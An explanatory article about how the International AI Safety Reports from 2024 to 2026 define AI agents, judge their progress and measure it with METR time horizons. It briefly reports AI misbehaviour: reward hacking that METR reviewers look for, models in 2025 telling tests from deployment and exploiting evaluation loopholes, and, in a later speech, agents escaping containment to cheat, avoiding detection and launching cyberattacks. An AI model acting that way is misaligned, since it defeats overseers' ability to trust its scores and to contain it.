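# AI agents and autonomous task completion in the International AI Safety Reports, 2024 to 2026

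## The reports and what they mean by an AI agent

The International AI Safety Reports summarise the scientific evidence on what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what risks it brings, and how people can manage those risks. They focus on general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, which can perform a wide variety of tasks or which developers can adapt to do so. This includes AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a computer program, with little or no human oversight.

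### The series

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. The first publication, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, the month of the next summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts put together this interim version in about six months, and it is usually called the Interim Report.

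The first full edition, the 2025 Report, followed in January 2025. It had 96 contributors, according to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Two short Key Updates came out between the annual editions. The first appeared on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *First key update* (2025), and the second in November 2025. The second full edition, the 2026 Report, came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts.

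Because AI changes by the month, the date when the writers stopped collecting evidence matters more than the publication date. That cutoff was 5 December 2024 for the 2025 Report and the start of December 2025 for the 2026 Report. The Interim Report's introduction gives no cutoff, so its publication month is the safest guide. After the experts finished writing the 2025 Report but before its publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a chair's note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished.

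The writing team is independent and has full discretion over the content. Governments and international bodies nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members for the Interim Report, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development joined them for the 2025 Report. The United States had a nominee on both of those panels but is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues list for 2026. For the Interim Report, panel members could also record disagreements, and Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland objected that the general tone was excessively negative. AI companies had no part in the Interim Report because Bengio wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, but several, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, reviewed both full editions.

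The writers do not recommend policies in any of these publications. They describe agents' abilities, possible harms and gaps in the evidence, but give no view on whether governments should restrict agents. When reading any number in the series, it helps to know that a star in the reference lists marks a source published by an AI company, or a preprint (a paper released before peer review) with at least half of its authors working for such companies.

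### From model to agent

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus whatever makes them useful to people, such as a chat window, a content filter or access to the web. In the Interim Report's example, GPT-4 is a model, or "engine", and the ChatGPT app is a system.

A language model on its own only produces text. To open a file or press a button, it needs a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop of acting and observing. The Interim Report gives the example of AutoGPT, an early agent that ran on GPT-4. Its scaffold did not change GPT-4 itself, but prompted it to break a high-level task into sub-tasks, hand sub-tasks to other copies of itself, save important information and browse the internet.

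Suppose a shop's program crashes whenever someone asks for the average order on a day without sales, and the shop's programmer gives the problem to an agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing the programmer's request and a list of available tools: search the code, read a file, change a file, run the tests. The model outputs a short plan and a request to search the code for the word "average". Nothing has happened to the program yet. The scaffold finds the search request in the model's text, runs the search, adds the result below the earlier text and calls the model again.

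Using the search result, the model requests the file that contains the function. The function divides the day's takings by the number of orders, so it divides by zero on a day with no orders. The model requests an edit that makes the function return zero on such days, and then a test run. One test still fails because the monthly report now counts those days as having an average of zero, which lowers the monthly figure. The model revises the edit so that the function returns "no value" on those days and the monthly report skips them. The tests pass. The model then outputs a message to the programmer with no tool request, which the scaffold treats as the signal to stop.

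A chatbot asked once for a repair would have returned the first edit, which was wrong. The agent received the failed test result, which contradicted its plan, and took it into account in its next action. Bengio and colleagues describe this more abstractly, as a model that iteratively plans, reasons and uses tools. The model's input grows with every round, so on long tasks the scaffold also has to select what to keep, and much of what people call an agent's memory is this selection.

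The same bug could become a task in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. To build a benchmark from bugs, researchers would save a copy of each program from before the repair, give every agent the same description of the fault, and run tests the agent had not seen after it attempted a fix. An agent's score is the share of bugs for which the tests pass. SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark that appears in both full reports, works roughly this way.

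Such scores are easy to compare but also easy to over-interpret. They depend only on whether the tests pass, so a clumsy repair counts as much as a clean one. The tasks may also have appeared in the models' training data, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. The 2025 Report's glossary describes a benchmark's tasks as "designed to represent real-world usage", which the 2026 glossary weakens slightly to "often designed".

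### Three definitions

Each of the three reports has a glossary with an entry for "AI agent", and the entries differ.

| | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | AI system | General-purpose AI | AI system |
| Task | Several steps, towards a "high-level goal" | Several steps, with uncertain outcomes on the way | "Complex tasks", in pursuit of goals |
| Planning | Not in the entry | Makes plans to achieve goals | Not in the entry |
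| Adapting | Not in the entry | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and surroundings | Examples only: browsing, email, instructions to physical equipment | Interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web | The same, and "use tools" |
| Delegating to other agents | Not in the entry | Given as an example | Given as an example |
| Human oversight | Little or none | Little to none | Little to none |

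The 2024 Interim Report defines an agent as a system "capable of accomplishing" tasks of several steps, without specifying how. The 2025 definition describes how the system behaves, saying that it makes plans, adapts, and copes with outcomes that nobody knows in advance. It also replaces "accomplishing" with "perform", which is a slightly weaker requirement because a system that often fails can still perform a task in some sense. The Interim Report does have a glossary entry for adaptivity, but does not link it to agents.

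The 2026 entry no longer mentions planning or uncertain outcomes, and it drops the words "general-purpose". It also replaces "multi-step" with the vaguer "complex" and moves tool use from the examples into the definition itself. It is hard to tell how much the writers meant by each change. The 2026 report still mentions planning where it explains how agents work, and a separate entry defines "autonomous planning" as the ability to develop and execute strategies of several steps with little or no human guidance. The report also still lists agents as a type of general-purpose AI.

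That list shows the change better than the glossary does. The Interim Report's examples of general-purpose AI ranged from chatbots to predictors of molecular structure, with no category for agents. The 2025 Report had an agent category with three entries, including AutoGPT and The AI Scientist, an attempt to automate research. By 2026 the category included commercial products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code.

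### Hard cases

A chatbot that looks up tomorrow's weather on the web before answering meets the tool and oversight criteria, because it uses a search tool and nobody checks the search. It still fails the 2024 wording, because it takes one step and has no larger goal, and the 2025 wording, because it has nothing to plan. Under the 2026 wording, only "complex" and "adaptively" exclude it, and a question that takes one search and a great deal of reasoning would be a borderline case.

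A fixed workflow is harder to classify, and no other case here depends as much on the 2025 rewording. For example, a script might collect a firm's invoices every night, use a language model to extract the amount from each, enter the amounts in a spreadsheet and email the total to an accountant. Read literally, the 2024 definition covers this script, because it has several steps, serves a goal and runs unattended. The two later definitions exclude it, because a programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance and the script will not try another way to read an invoice in a strange format.

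A coding assistant that asks for approval at every step could be the same as the shop's bug-fixing agent, except that the scaffold holds each tool request until the programmer clicks "yes". All three definitions exclude it, because they require an agent to work with little or no oversight and here the oversight is constant. Bengio and colleagues call this arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that people review and approve actions before the system executes them. But the model and its loop are the same in both versions. Claude Code, which is on their list of agents, can run with or without approval prompts. On a strict reading, the program becomes an agent when its user changes a setting, which seems wrong, especially if the user has been clicking "yes" without reading.

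A team of agents can defensibly be counted as one agent or as several. AutoGPT already shared out work among copies of one model, and the definition has mentioned delegation since 2025. The 2026 Report has an entry for a "multi-agent system", a network of agents that may adapt to one another and may cooperate or compete. Yet its list of agents includes Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others, as a single item. The definitions are clearer about oversight, since all three refer to *human* oversight. If one agent checks another's repair and no person looks at it, the team still works with little or no oversight.

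### Autonomy as a matter of degree

The approval case is awkward only if every system either is or isn't an agent, and the reports use the term more loosely. Bengio and colleagues describe different amounts of human oversight: "little to no" in the glossary, "limited" in the introduction, and "much less oversight or assistance" in the chapter that explains agents. None of the three glossaries divides oversight into numbered levels.

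For the shop's bug, the programmer could supervise the system to different degrees. She might approve every tool request, or only those that change a file. She might let the system work undisturbed and read the finished repair before it goes live. Or she might let repairs go live automatically and look into them only when a customer complains. The model and the tools could be identical in every case. Everyone would call the system an agent in the last case, but it would not count as one under the glossaries' definitions if she approved every request, and where to draw the line between those cases is a matter of convention.

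Autonomy depends on how specific the instructions are as well as how often a human checks the work. The Interim Report defines autonomy as the capacity to operate, act or decide "without the express intent or oversight of a human", and intent is separate from oversight. The instruction "Return no value when there are no orders" leaves the system almost nothing to decide. "Stop the crash" lets it choose the repair, and "Keep the shop's software working" also leaves it to find out what needs repair. An unsupervised agent with the narrowest of these instructions may have less room to act than a supervised one with the broadest, so a single scale from low to high autonomy would put some pairs of systems in the wrong order.

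For the same reason, calling a new system "more autonomous" can mean two things. Its owners may have stopped checking it, which is a deployment decision and may not reflect its ability. Or the system may be able to get further before it needs help, which is a property researchers can measure. The benchmark results in the reports are evidence about ability, while the worry about reduced oversight concerns both ability and deployment decisions.

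### Why a score belongs to the model and the scaffold together

Agent benchmarks test a model in a scaffold, and the scaffold affects the score. Listing the score under the model's name alone, as is usual, is therefore misleading.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a scaffold can change a score. Suppose a model's first repair is right for 40% of the bugs in a benchmark. In a scaffold that submits the first repair, the model scores 40%. If the scaffold instead runs tests and allows up to three attempts, each with an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the same model scores about 78%. Real gains would be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a bug once will often misunderstand it again, and because the agent's own tests may pass a repair that the benchmark's tests reject. But the score would still rise, and someone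 who saw only the two scores might well think they came from different models.

The 2025 Report cites some evidence on the size of such effects from a 2023 review by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which covered 16 methods for improving a model after its initial training. The methods included scaffolding, tool use, better prompts and further training. They generally used less than 1% of the computing power of the initial training, and they improved capabilities about as much as five times more initial training would have. Because the review covers a mixture of methods, it does not isolate the effect of scaffolding.

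Published comparisons between models also mix the effects of the model with those of the software around it. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, OpenAI's o1 scored 83% and its earlier GPT-4o scored 13%. Bengio attributes o1's gains to a combination of more advanced scaffolding and training methods, and it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed. The chart accompanying his note on o3 has a similar caution that some of the newer models, including o3, benefited from improved scaffolding and more computation during the test. Rising scores on such a chart therefore reflect improvements in whole systems, including the software around the models.

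Bengio and colleagues attribute the increasingly powerful agents of 2025 to advances in how developers combine models with tools. They also note that some notable results from AI in scientific research have depended less on the raw power of the latest models than on good system integration. Readers comparing editions therefore can't assume that a 2026 agent's higher score than a 2024 agent's reflects an equal improvement in the underlying model.

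Low scores need even more care to interpret. Bengio points out in the Interim Report that researchers never observe a capability directly, but infer it from behaviour in particular settings. Those settings include the available tools, and a system with internet access and a browser can do things it could not do without them. A failed benchmark therefore shows only that one model failed in one scaffold, with the tools and number of attempts the testers allowed. Users have found better methods after a model's release, and some took very little effort, such as telling the model to "think step-by-step".

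## How the reports' judgment of agents changed

In May 2024, the Interim Report described agents as an early and unreliable technology and discussed them mostly as a source of risk. In February 2026, the 2026 Report listed autonomous operation with mathematics and coding as areas of especially strong progress. The change came in stages. Both the wording and its place in each document matter, because many readers of such reports read only the summary.

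### The Interim Report: last of seven risk factors

Agents barely appear in the Interim Report's chapter on capabilities. The chapter pairs six skills with six limitations (knowledge with inconsistency, for instance), and carrying out long tasks is not among the skills. The closest example is an experiment in which 25 characters powered by ChatGPT ran a virtual town and behaved somewhat like people. The chapter also lists what most experts agreed AI could and could not do, and neither list includes working autonomously.

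The chapter on risks assesses agents in two places. The section on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which society can no longer constrain an AI system, says briefly that developers were beginning to build agents, which so far had "only very limited capabilities". The fuller assessment is in section 4.4.1, which covers seven technical factors that each contribute to many risks, including how little developers understand about the inner workings of their models and, last, increasing autonomy. Bengio writes there that agents had "early forms of many autonomous capabilities" but lacked reliability on complex tasks. They could do many simple tasks alone, but had particular trouble with tasks of many steps.

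The report says plainly that agents are unreliable, and it is nearly as definite that "advancement has been rapid". Its evidence is that accuracy on two difficult benchmarks, one for general problem-solving and one for software engineering, had risen 2.2-fold and 7.1-fold within a few months, compared with strong baselines that used GPT-4. The report gives only these ratios, not the scores. A large ratio can make a weak agent look impressive, since an agent that improves from 2% to 14% has improved sevenfold but still fails about 86% of the time. The report is more careful about the future, saying that agents' capabilities "could continue to increase", given the growing investment, and would need careful monitoring.

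The first publication already reported rapid progress in agents, but only after more than sixty pages. Its executive summary mentions the development of agents as a risk factor and reports that some experts feared a loss of control if efforts to build autonomous AI succeeded. The summary does not cover how well agents worked or how fast they were improving.

### The 2025 Report: into the key findings

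Eight months later, agents came second in the key findings, a two-page list at the front of the 2025 Report. The finding is mostly about investment. Bengio writes that many companies were investing in agents as "a potential direction for further advancement". He states the benefits conditionally, saying that sophisticated agents would be able to use computers for longer projects than current systems could. The finding doesn't cover how well existing agents worked.

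The end of the executive summary lists technical features of AI that make its risks hard to manage. It says that most agents were "not yet reliable enough for widespread use". "Most" allows for exceptions, though the summary names none, and "yet" implies that the problem is temporary. The same sentence adds that companies had made progress in recent months.

The most specific judgment is in the 2025 report's chapter on current capabilities, which follows the Interim Report in listing what AI can and cannot do. In 2024 most experts agreed that AI could assist programmers and write short programs. In 2025 the matching entry was "small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks". The list of things AI could not do still included household robotics and consistently avoiding false statements. It no longer included developing entirely novel complex ideas, and it had a new entry: "Independently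 executing long projects, such as multi-day programming or research projects".

The new entry in the list is more likely a sign of progress than a setback, because a system's inability to do several days' work is only worth pointing out once it can do some shorter work.

The report also cites no survey to support the phrase "most experts agree". The evidence in the same chapter concerns much shorter work. In one evaluation, agents attempted 77 tasks, which ranged from exploiting simple website weaknesses to training machine learning models. Agents built on the best models of the time succeeded at nearly 40%, about the same rate as people who had at most 30 minutes for each task. On seven harder tasks that imitated AI research, OpenAI's o1 made some progress on two but fully solved neither. A comparison with people who have half an hour doesn't show what an agent would achieve in several days,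 so the entry on long projects must have rested largely on expert judgment and the observation that agents failed more as tasks became longer or more complex.

The descriptions of speed were not entirely consistent either. In the chapter on capabilities, Bengio calls progress on tests of web browsing, coding and research tasks "rapid". The executive summary's part on risks says researchers had seen only "modest" advances towards the abilities that a loss of control would probably require, such as programming and using computers autonomously. Both can be true if agents were improving fast but were still far from the level that those scenarios need. But someone who read only one of these passages would get a different impression of agents from someone who read only the other.

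### The chair's note on o3

The note on OpenAI's o3 model, a warning about the text that follows, comes before the key findings. According to Bengio, early results showed that o3 significantly outperformed every previous model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. It beat many human experts, though not all, on some of these tests. On one test of abstract reasoning, it achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

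The note is not about agents. Of the tests on its chart, SWE-bench is the closest to an agent's work, and Bengio points out that there was no public information about how o3 performed on more open-ended tasks. The key findings on current capabilities and on future progress have footnotes referring to the note, as does the summary box that contains the entry on multi-day projects. The key finding on agents and the sentence about widespread use have no such footnote.

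Even so, the note was a reason to treat the judgment of agents as provisional. Elsewhere, the 2025 Report describes the step-by-step problem-solving of o1, an earlier model, as an important step towards agents. It also says experts disagreed about whether more computing power would fix certain weaknesses, including unreliability on extended computer tasks. Bengio thought o3's results suggested that giving a model more computing power for each problem "may help overcome previous limitations". If that was right, agents built on such models would improve too, and the statement that most agents were not ready for widespread use might have begun to go out of date before the report was published.

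### The Key Updates

The first Key Update, in October 2025, has a section headed "AI systems are improving at autonomous operation", while the equivalent heading in the Interim Report was about what developers were "working to create". Bengio writes in the update that agents could complete only small-scale tasks in limited demonstrations a year earlier, but that by the time of the update some could plan and complete multi-step tasks over extended periods.

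The update says this improvement applies to "some" agents, that their reliability was limited, and that the evidence came largely from controlled environments. Companies and users were deploying agents in limited ways, for example to search the web, develop software or plan trips, with mixed results. Performance was still limited on complex applications in realistic settings. The update also mentions new research proposals for breaking goals into sub-tasks, coordinating several agents and keeping memory across longer projects, but Bengio writes that these methods *would* allow agents to do such things and does not attribute them to existing products.

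The update describes agents "one year ago" as handling "small-scale tasks in limited demonstrations", which is harsher than the 2025 Report's assessment. Using evidence up to December 2024, that report said agents succeeded at tasks of low to medium complexity and roughly matched people with a 30-minute limit. The update may be describing public products rather than test results, but its contrast between "one year ago" and "now" looks sharper than the two publications support.

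Autonomous operation was also not yet among the highlights of the October update, where Bengio lists major advances in "mathematics, coding, and scientific research" but includes no separate item on agents. Greater autonomy appears in the foreword, which attributes it to new training techniques, and in the body. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave it more prominence. The department reduced the update to three key findings, one of which was that AI systems were getting better at acting autonomously. The second update came out on 25 November and dealt with technical safeguards and risk management, according to the department's *Second key update* (2025), so the October update was the last assessment focused on capabilities before the next full edition.

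### The 2026 Report: a headline area of progress

A page near the front of the 2026 Report lists notable developments since the previous edition. The first is that AI capabilities had continued to improve, "especially in mathematics, coding, and autonomous operation". This is the most prominent and most confident statement about agents in the series, made without qualifiers such as "some" or "could".

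The evidence for this claim is weaker than its wording suggests. For mathematics, Bengio and colleagues cite gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. For coding, they report that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They give no separate figure for autonomous operation and evidently mean the coding figure to count for both. That is reasonable, since an agent that completes a half-hour programming task is operating autonomously, but the figure supports a claim about autonomous programming much better than one about autonomy in general.

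In 2024 and 2025 the main judgment was that agents lacked reliability, but the 2026 report uses "reliably" to describe something agents could do. It limits the word to "some tasks" of a stated length, so it does not contradict the earlier judgments, which were about complex tasks and widespread use.

Bengio and colleagues qualify the headline finding. They call performance "jagged" because leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, and in the executive summary they say AI struggles, for example, to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. This matters especially for agents, because an agent that cannot recover from a small early mistake may waste all the steps after it.

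Summaries sometimes omit such reservations. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), says of agents only that they "are becoming more autonomous". DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, represented Germany on the report's advisory panel.

### Since February 2026

The 2026 Report appears to be the latest publication in the series. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted only the two Key Updates from 2025 when it updated its pages on 1 June 2026. A separate United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That report is easy to mistake for a new edition because Bengio also co-chairs the panel and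 the subjects overlap. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues describe their work as a complement to the panel's, which covers broader concerns such as human rights and fairness.

Bengio has since gone well beyond the reports in his personal statements. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), he said that in recent months agents from leading companies had acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions". By his account, they had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. The speech does not update the reports' judgment, since each edition has a disclaimer that the report does not, or does not necessarily, represent the chair's views. But it shows how much can happen after a report's evidence cutoff, which for the 2026 Report was the start of December 2025, more than nine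 months before the speech.

### Why the judgment changed

Agents may have improved, researchers may have become better at measuring them, or the writers may have decided to pay them more attention. These explanations are compatible, and the texts contain some evidence for each. They also have to fit what stayed the same:

| Publication | Pace of progress | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | Agents' "advancement has been rapid" | Agents "particularly unreliable" when a task has many steps |
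| 2025 Report | "Rapid progress" on tests of agents' work | Agents "still struggle with work that requires many steps" |
| First Key Update | Coding "advanced particularly quickly" | Some agents complete multi-step tasks, with "limitations on reliability" |
| 2026 Report | AI capabilities "improving rapidly but unevenly" | AI systems have trouble "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" |

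The reports' estimates of what agents could already do changed between editions. No edition described progress as slow, and every edition said that agents had trouble with long tasks. The right-hand column looks more stable than it is, because "many steps" and "longer" have no fixed length and could mean ten minutes of work in one edition and several hours in another.

#### Better systems

The best evidence that agents themselves improved comes from giving successive agents the same tests, because a new measurement method or editorial policy can't raise scores on a fixed set of tasks. In the first Key Update, Bengio reports that the best models solved almost none of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2024 and over 60% by mid-2025. The update also compares leading systems a year apart by the length of the tasks they could complete with a 50% success rate, which rose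 from 18 minutes to over two hours.

Fixed tests have a weakness too, since models may have seen the problems in training, and Bengio cites signs that this happened with SWE-bench Verified. Memorisation could account for part of the rise in that score. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because the experts' lists also moved from short programs to small and medium-sized engineering tasks between 2024 and 2025.

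However, the improvement was narrower than the phrase "autonomous operation" implies. Most of the strong results came from software, where a program can check the answer. In simulations of office work and customer service, Bengio found that even the best agents still failed most of the time. In late 2025, the answer to whether agents could take over general office work was much closer to the 2025 Report's answer than headlines suggested.

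#### Better measurements

The measurements also improved, which seems to have made the judgment more precise but not much more favourable. In 2024 the reports described agents' performance with low scores, two ratios and the phrase "many steps". The 2025 Report added a comparison with people working under a time limit. By October 2025 the reports expressed progress in hours and minutes of human work, which is much more informative about what an agent might be useful for.

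Better measurement was probably not the main cause, since none of the later passages on agents attributes the progress to abilities that earlier tests had missed. The Interim Report did warn, though, that tests can underestimate models because of limits on how testers prompt them and combine them with other software. More demanding measures also produced lower figures. The 2026 Report gives half an hour, compared with two hours in the Key Update, because it counts tasks that agents complete reliably rather than half the time.

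Testing also became harder in some respects. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 models more often distinguished tests from real deployment and exploited loopholes in evaluations, which can make their scores too high or too low. The first Key Update also calls for better ways to evaluate agents in real use. By 2026, the available measures were more informative than in 2024, but there were also new reasons to doubt any single result.

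#### A changed focus

Editorial decisions explain much about where the judgment appears. The Interim Report is the clearest case, since it presents its evidence of rapid progress in a late section on risk factors. In his closing note, Bengio explains that the short time available left many important issues unaddressed or only briefly covered. For the 2025 edition, the experts restructured the report to make it more relevant to policymakers, and agents moved to the front. Agents had become more reliable by then, but the key finding was about investment, so the move owed at least as much to companies' plans as to agents' abilities.

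The 2026 Report covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw names agentic models as one of the 2026 edition's subjects. The narrower scope left more room for agents, but it cannot explain why the Report ranked autonomous operation beside mathematics and coding, because that ranking is of capabilities and the dropped topics were all risks.

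The headline of the October 2025 Key Update listed mathematics, coding and scientific research as the areas of major advance. The February 2026 headline listed mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. Only about seven weeks separate the publication of the Key Update from the cutoff for the 2026 Report, which is very little time for agents to overtake scientific research. Science had not suffered a setback either, and Bengio and colleagues gave it a separate item on the same page, about the possible misuse of AI in developing biological weapons. They probably regrouped their findings and replaced scientific research with autonomous operation in the headline because the body of the Key Update had already described autonomous operation as improving.

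The lead writers changed too, from Daniel Privitera for the first two publications to Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl for the Key Update and the 2026 Report. New writers may describe similar evidence differently, as the update's severe account of the previous year suggests. The glossary definition of an agent was also changing. In the update, an agent acts "possibly using plans", a step towards the 2026 definition, which leaves planning out. These differences do not amount to a disagreement about how capable agents were.

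The evidence suggests that agents improved substantially, especially at programming, and that editorial choices made the improvement look more sudden than it was. In the reports' headlines, agents were nearly absent in 2024, a subject of investment in 2025, and a leading area of progress in 2026. The detailed sections describe a steadier change, with rapid gains from the start and continuing trouble with long tasks.

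## Task length as a measure of autonomous ability

An agent that solves 40% of the tasks in a benchmark could be impressive or useless, depending on how hard the tasks are. The reports address this by comparing agents with people. Since October 2025, much of their discussion of the speed of progress has relied on one such comparison, the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

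The time horizon measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox, who helped write the first Key Update, calls METR's chart of time horizons a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

### People with half an hour

In the 2025 Report's comparison on 77 tasks, agents succeeded nearly 40% of the time, about as often as people with a half-hour limit. This doesn't show that the agents could do half an hour of skilled work, because the half hour was a limit on the people, not the length of the tasks. Suppose people can finish 30 of the 77 tasks within half an hour and none of the others, which gives them 39%. An agent could match that rate by solving the same 30 tasks, or by solving 15 of them and 15 others that would take a person all day.

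The result also depends on the time limit. With eight hours for each task, people would have solved more, and the same agents would have looked worse. Nor does the comparison provide a convenient unit for progress. If the next year's agents solved 60% of the tasks, researchers would have to test people again to find the time limit at which people also solved 60%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

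In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assigned each task a length, then looked for the length at which an agent fails about half the time.

The study started with 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, which consists of eight-hour machine learning research problems. The other 66 were new tasks of one to 30 seconds, which allowed the study to include models from before 2023. One of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.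 A program scores every task.

METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed their work on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour and the ordinary average is 75 minutes. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers relied on their own estimates.

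Each agent then attempted the same tasks, about eight times per task, and the researchers scored each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as program speed, they set the pass mark at the level of human performance. They also gave less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR now runs each task six times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page of measurements. Before those runs, staff choose a scaffold for the model and adjust it on a separate set of tasks. Afterwards, reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without completing the task.

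The last step is to summarise each agent's results with a curve. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the length of the task in human time. Fitting the formula means finding the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two has the same effect on the exponent as going from four hours to eight.

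Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of length (that is, with logarithms to base 2). The formula gives these chances of success:

| Length of task for a person | Agent's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so at the 80% horizon the slope times the number of halvings equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 gives about 2.3 halvings. Halving 60 minutes 2.3 times divides it by about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

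The same calculation for 99% success gives a horizon of 18 seconds, which is one reason METR does not publish horizons at that level. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The invented agent is fairly typical of the models in the original study, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. In METR's August 2025 evaluation, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Both figures describe the same model on the same tasks, and someone who sees only one can easily misjudge what the model could do.

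#### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less.

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A given two-hour task therefore does not necessarily have an even chance of success, and the kind of job may matter as much as its length when someone is deciding whether to hand it over.

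The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

### The figures in the reports

The first Key Update reports a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours, which refers to the 50% horizon. The 2026 Report gives smaller figures, rising from under ten minutes to about half an hour. These fit an 80% success rate, since GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025 and the best earlier models had reached 20 minutes.

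The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can accomplish doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.3-fold in a year. Half an hour divided by 3.3 is about nine minutes, which is consistent with the figure of "under ten minutes" a year earlier.

The Key Update's figures fit a seven-month doubling time less well. At that rate, 18 minutes would have grown to about an hour in a year. Growth to over two hours is almost sevenfold and implies a doubling time of less than four and a half months. Yet the two publications cover largely the same period.

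Part of the explanation is that seven months is a long-run average. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For models from 2024 alone, it was 143 days, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. They also found that o3, released in April 2025, was well above the long-run trend. "Under ten minutes" is also only an upper limit. If the true figure was five minutes, the 80% horizon grew sixfold too. Each comparison uses the best model at the start and end of one year, so an error in either measurement changes the apparent growth rate substantially.

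The seven-month figure in the 2026 Report was the cautious choice because it was based on six years of data, and there were already signs that recent progress had been faster.

### From longer tasks to long projects

METR's chart became famous largely because of what its trend seems to imply about future agents. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, agents would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the underlying benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

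The writers of the 2026 Report did not go that far, and kept multi-day projects on the list of things AI could not do independently. To get from the chart to agents that complete long projects on their own, someone has to accept four premises:

1. The time a task takes a person is a good guide to its difficulty for an agent.
2. The test tasks resemble real work.
3. The trend continues.
4. What holds for software also holds in other fields.

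#### Human time as a guide to difficulty

The main evidence for this premise is that, in the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success from task to task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a paper on how success falls with task length, calls the resulting trend strikingly clear and takes this as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

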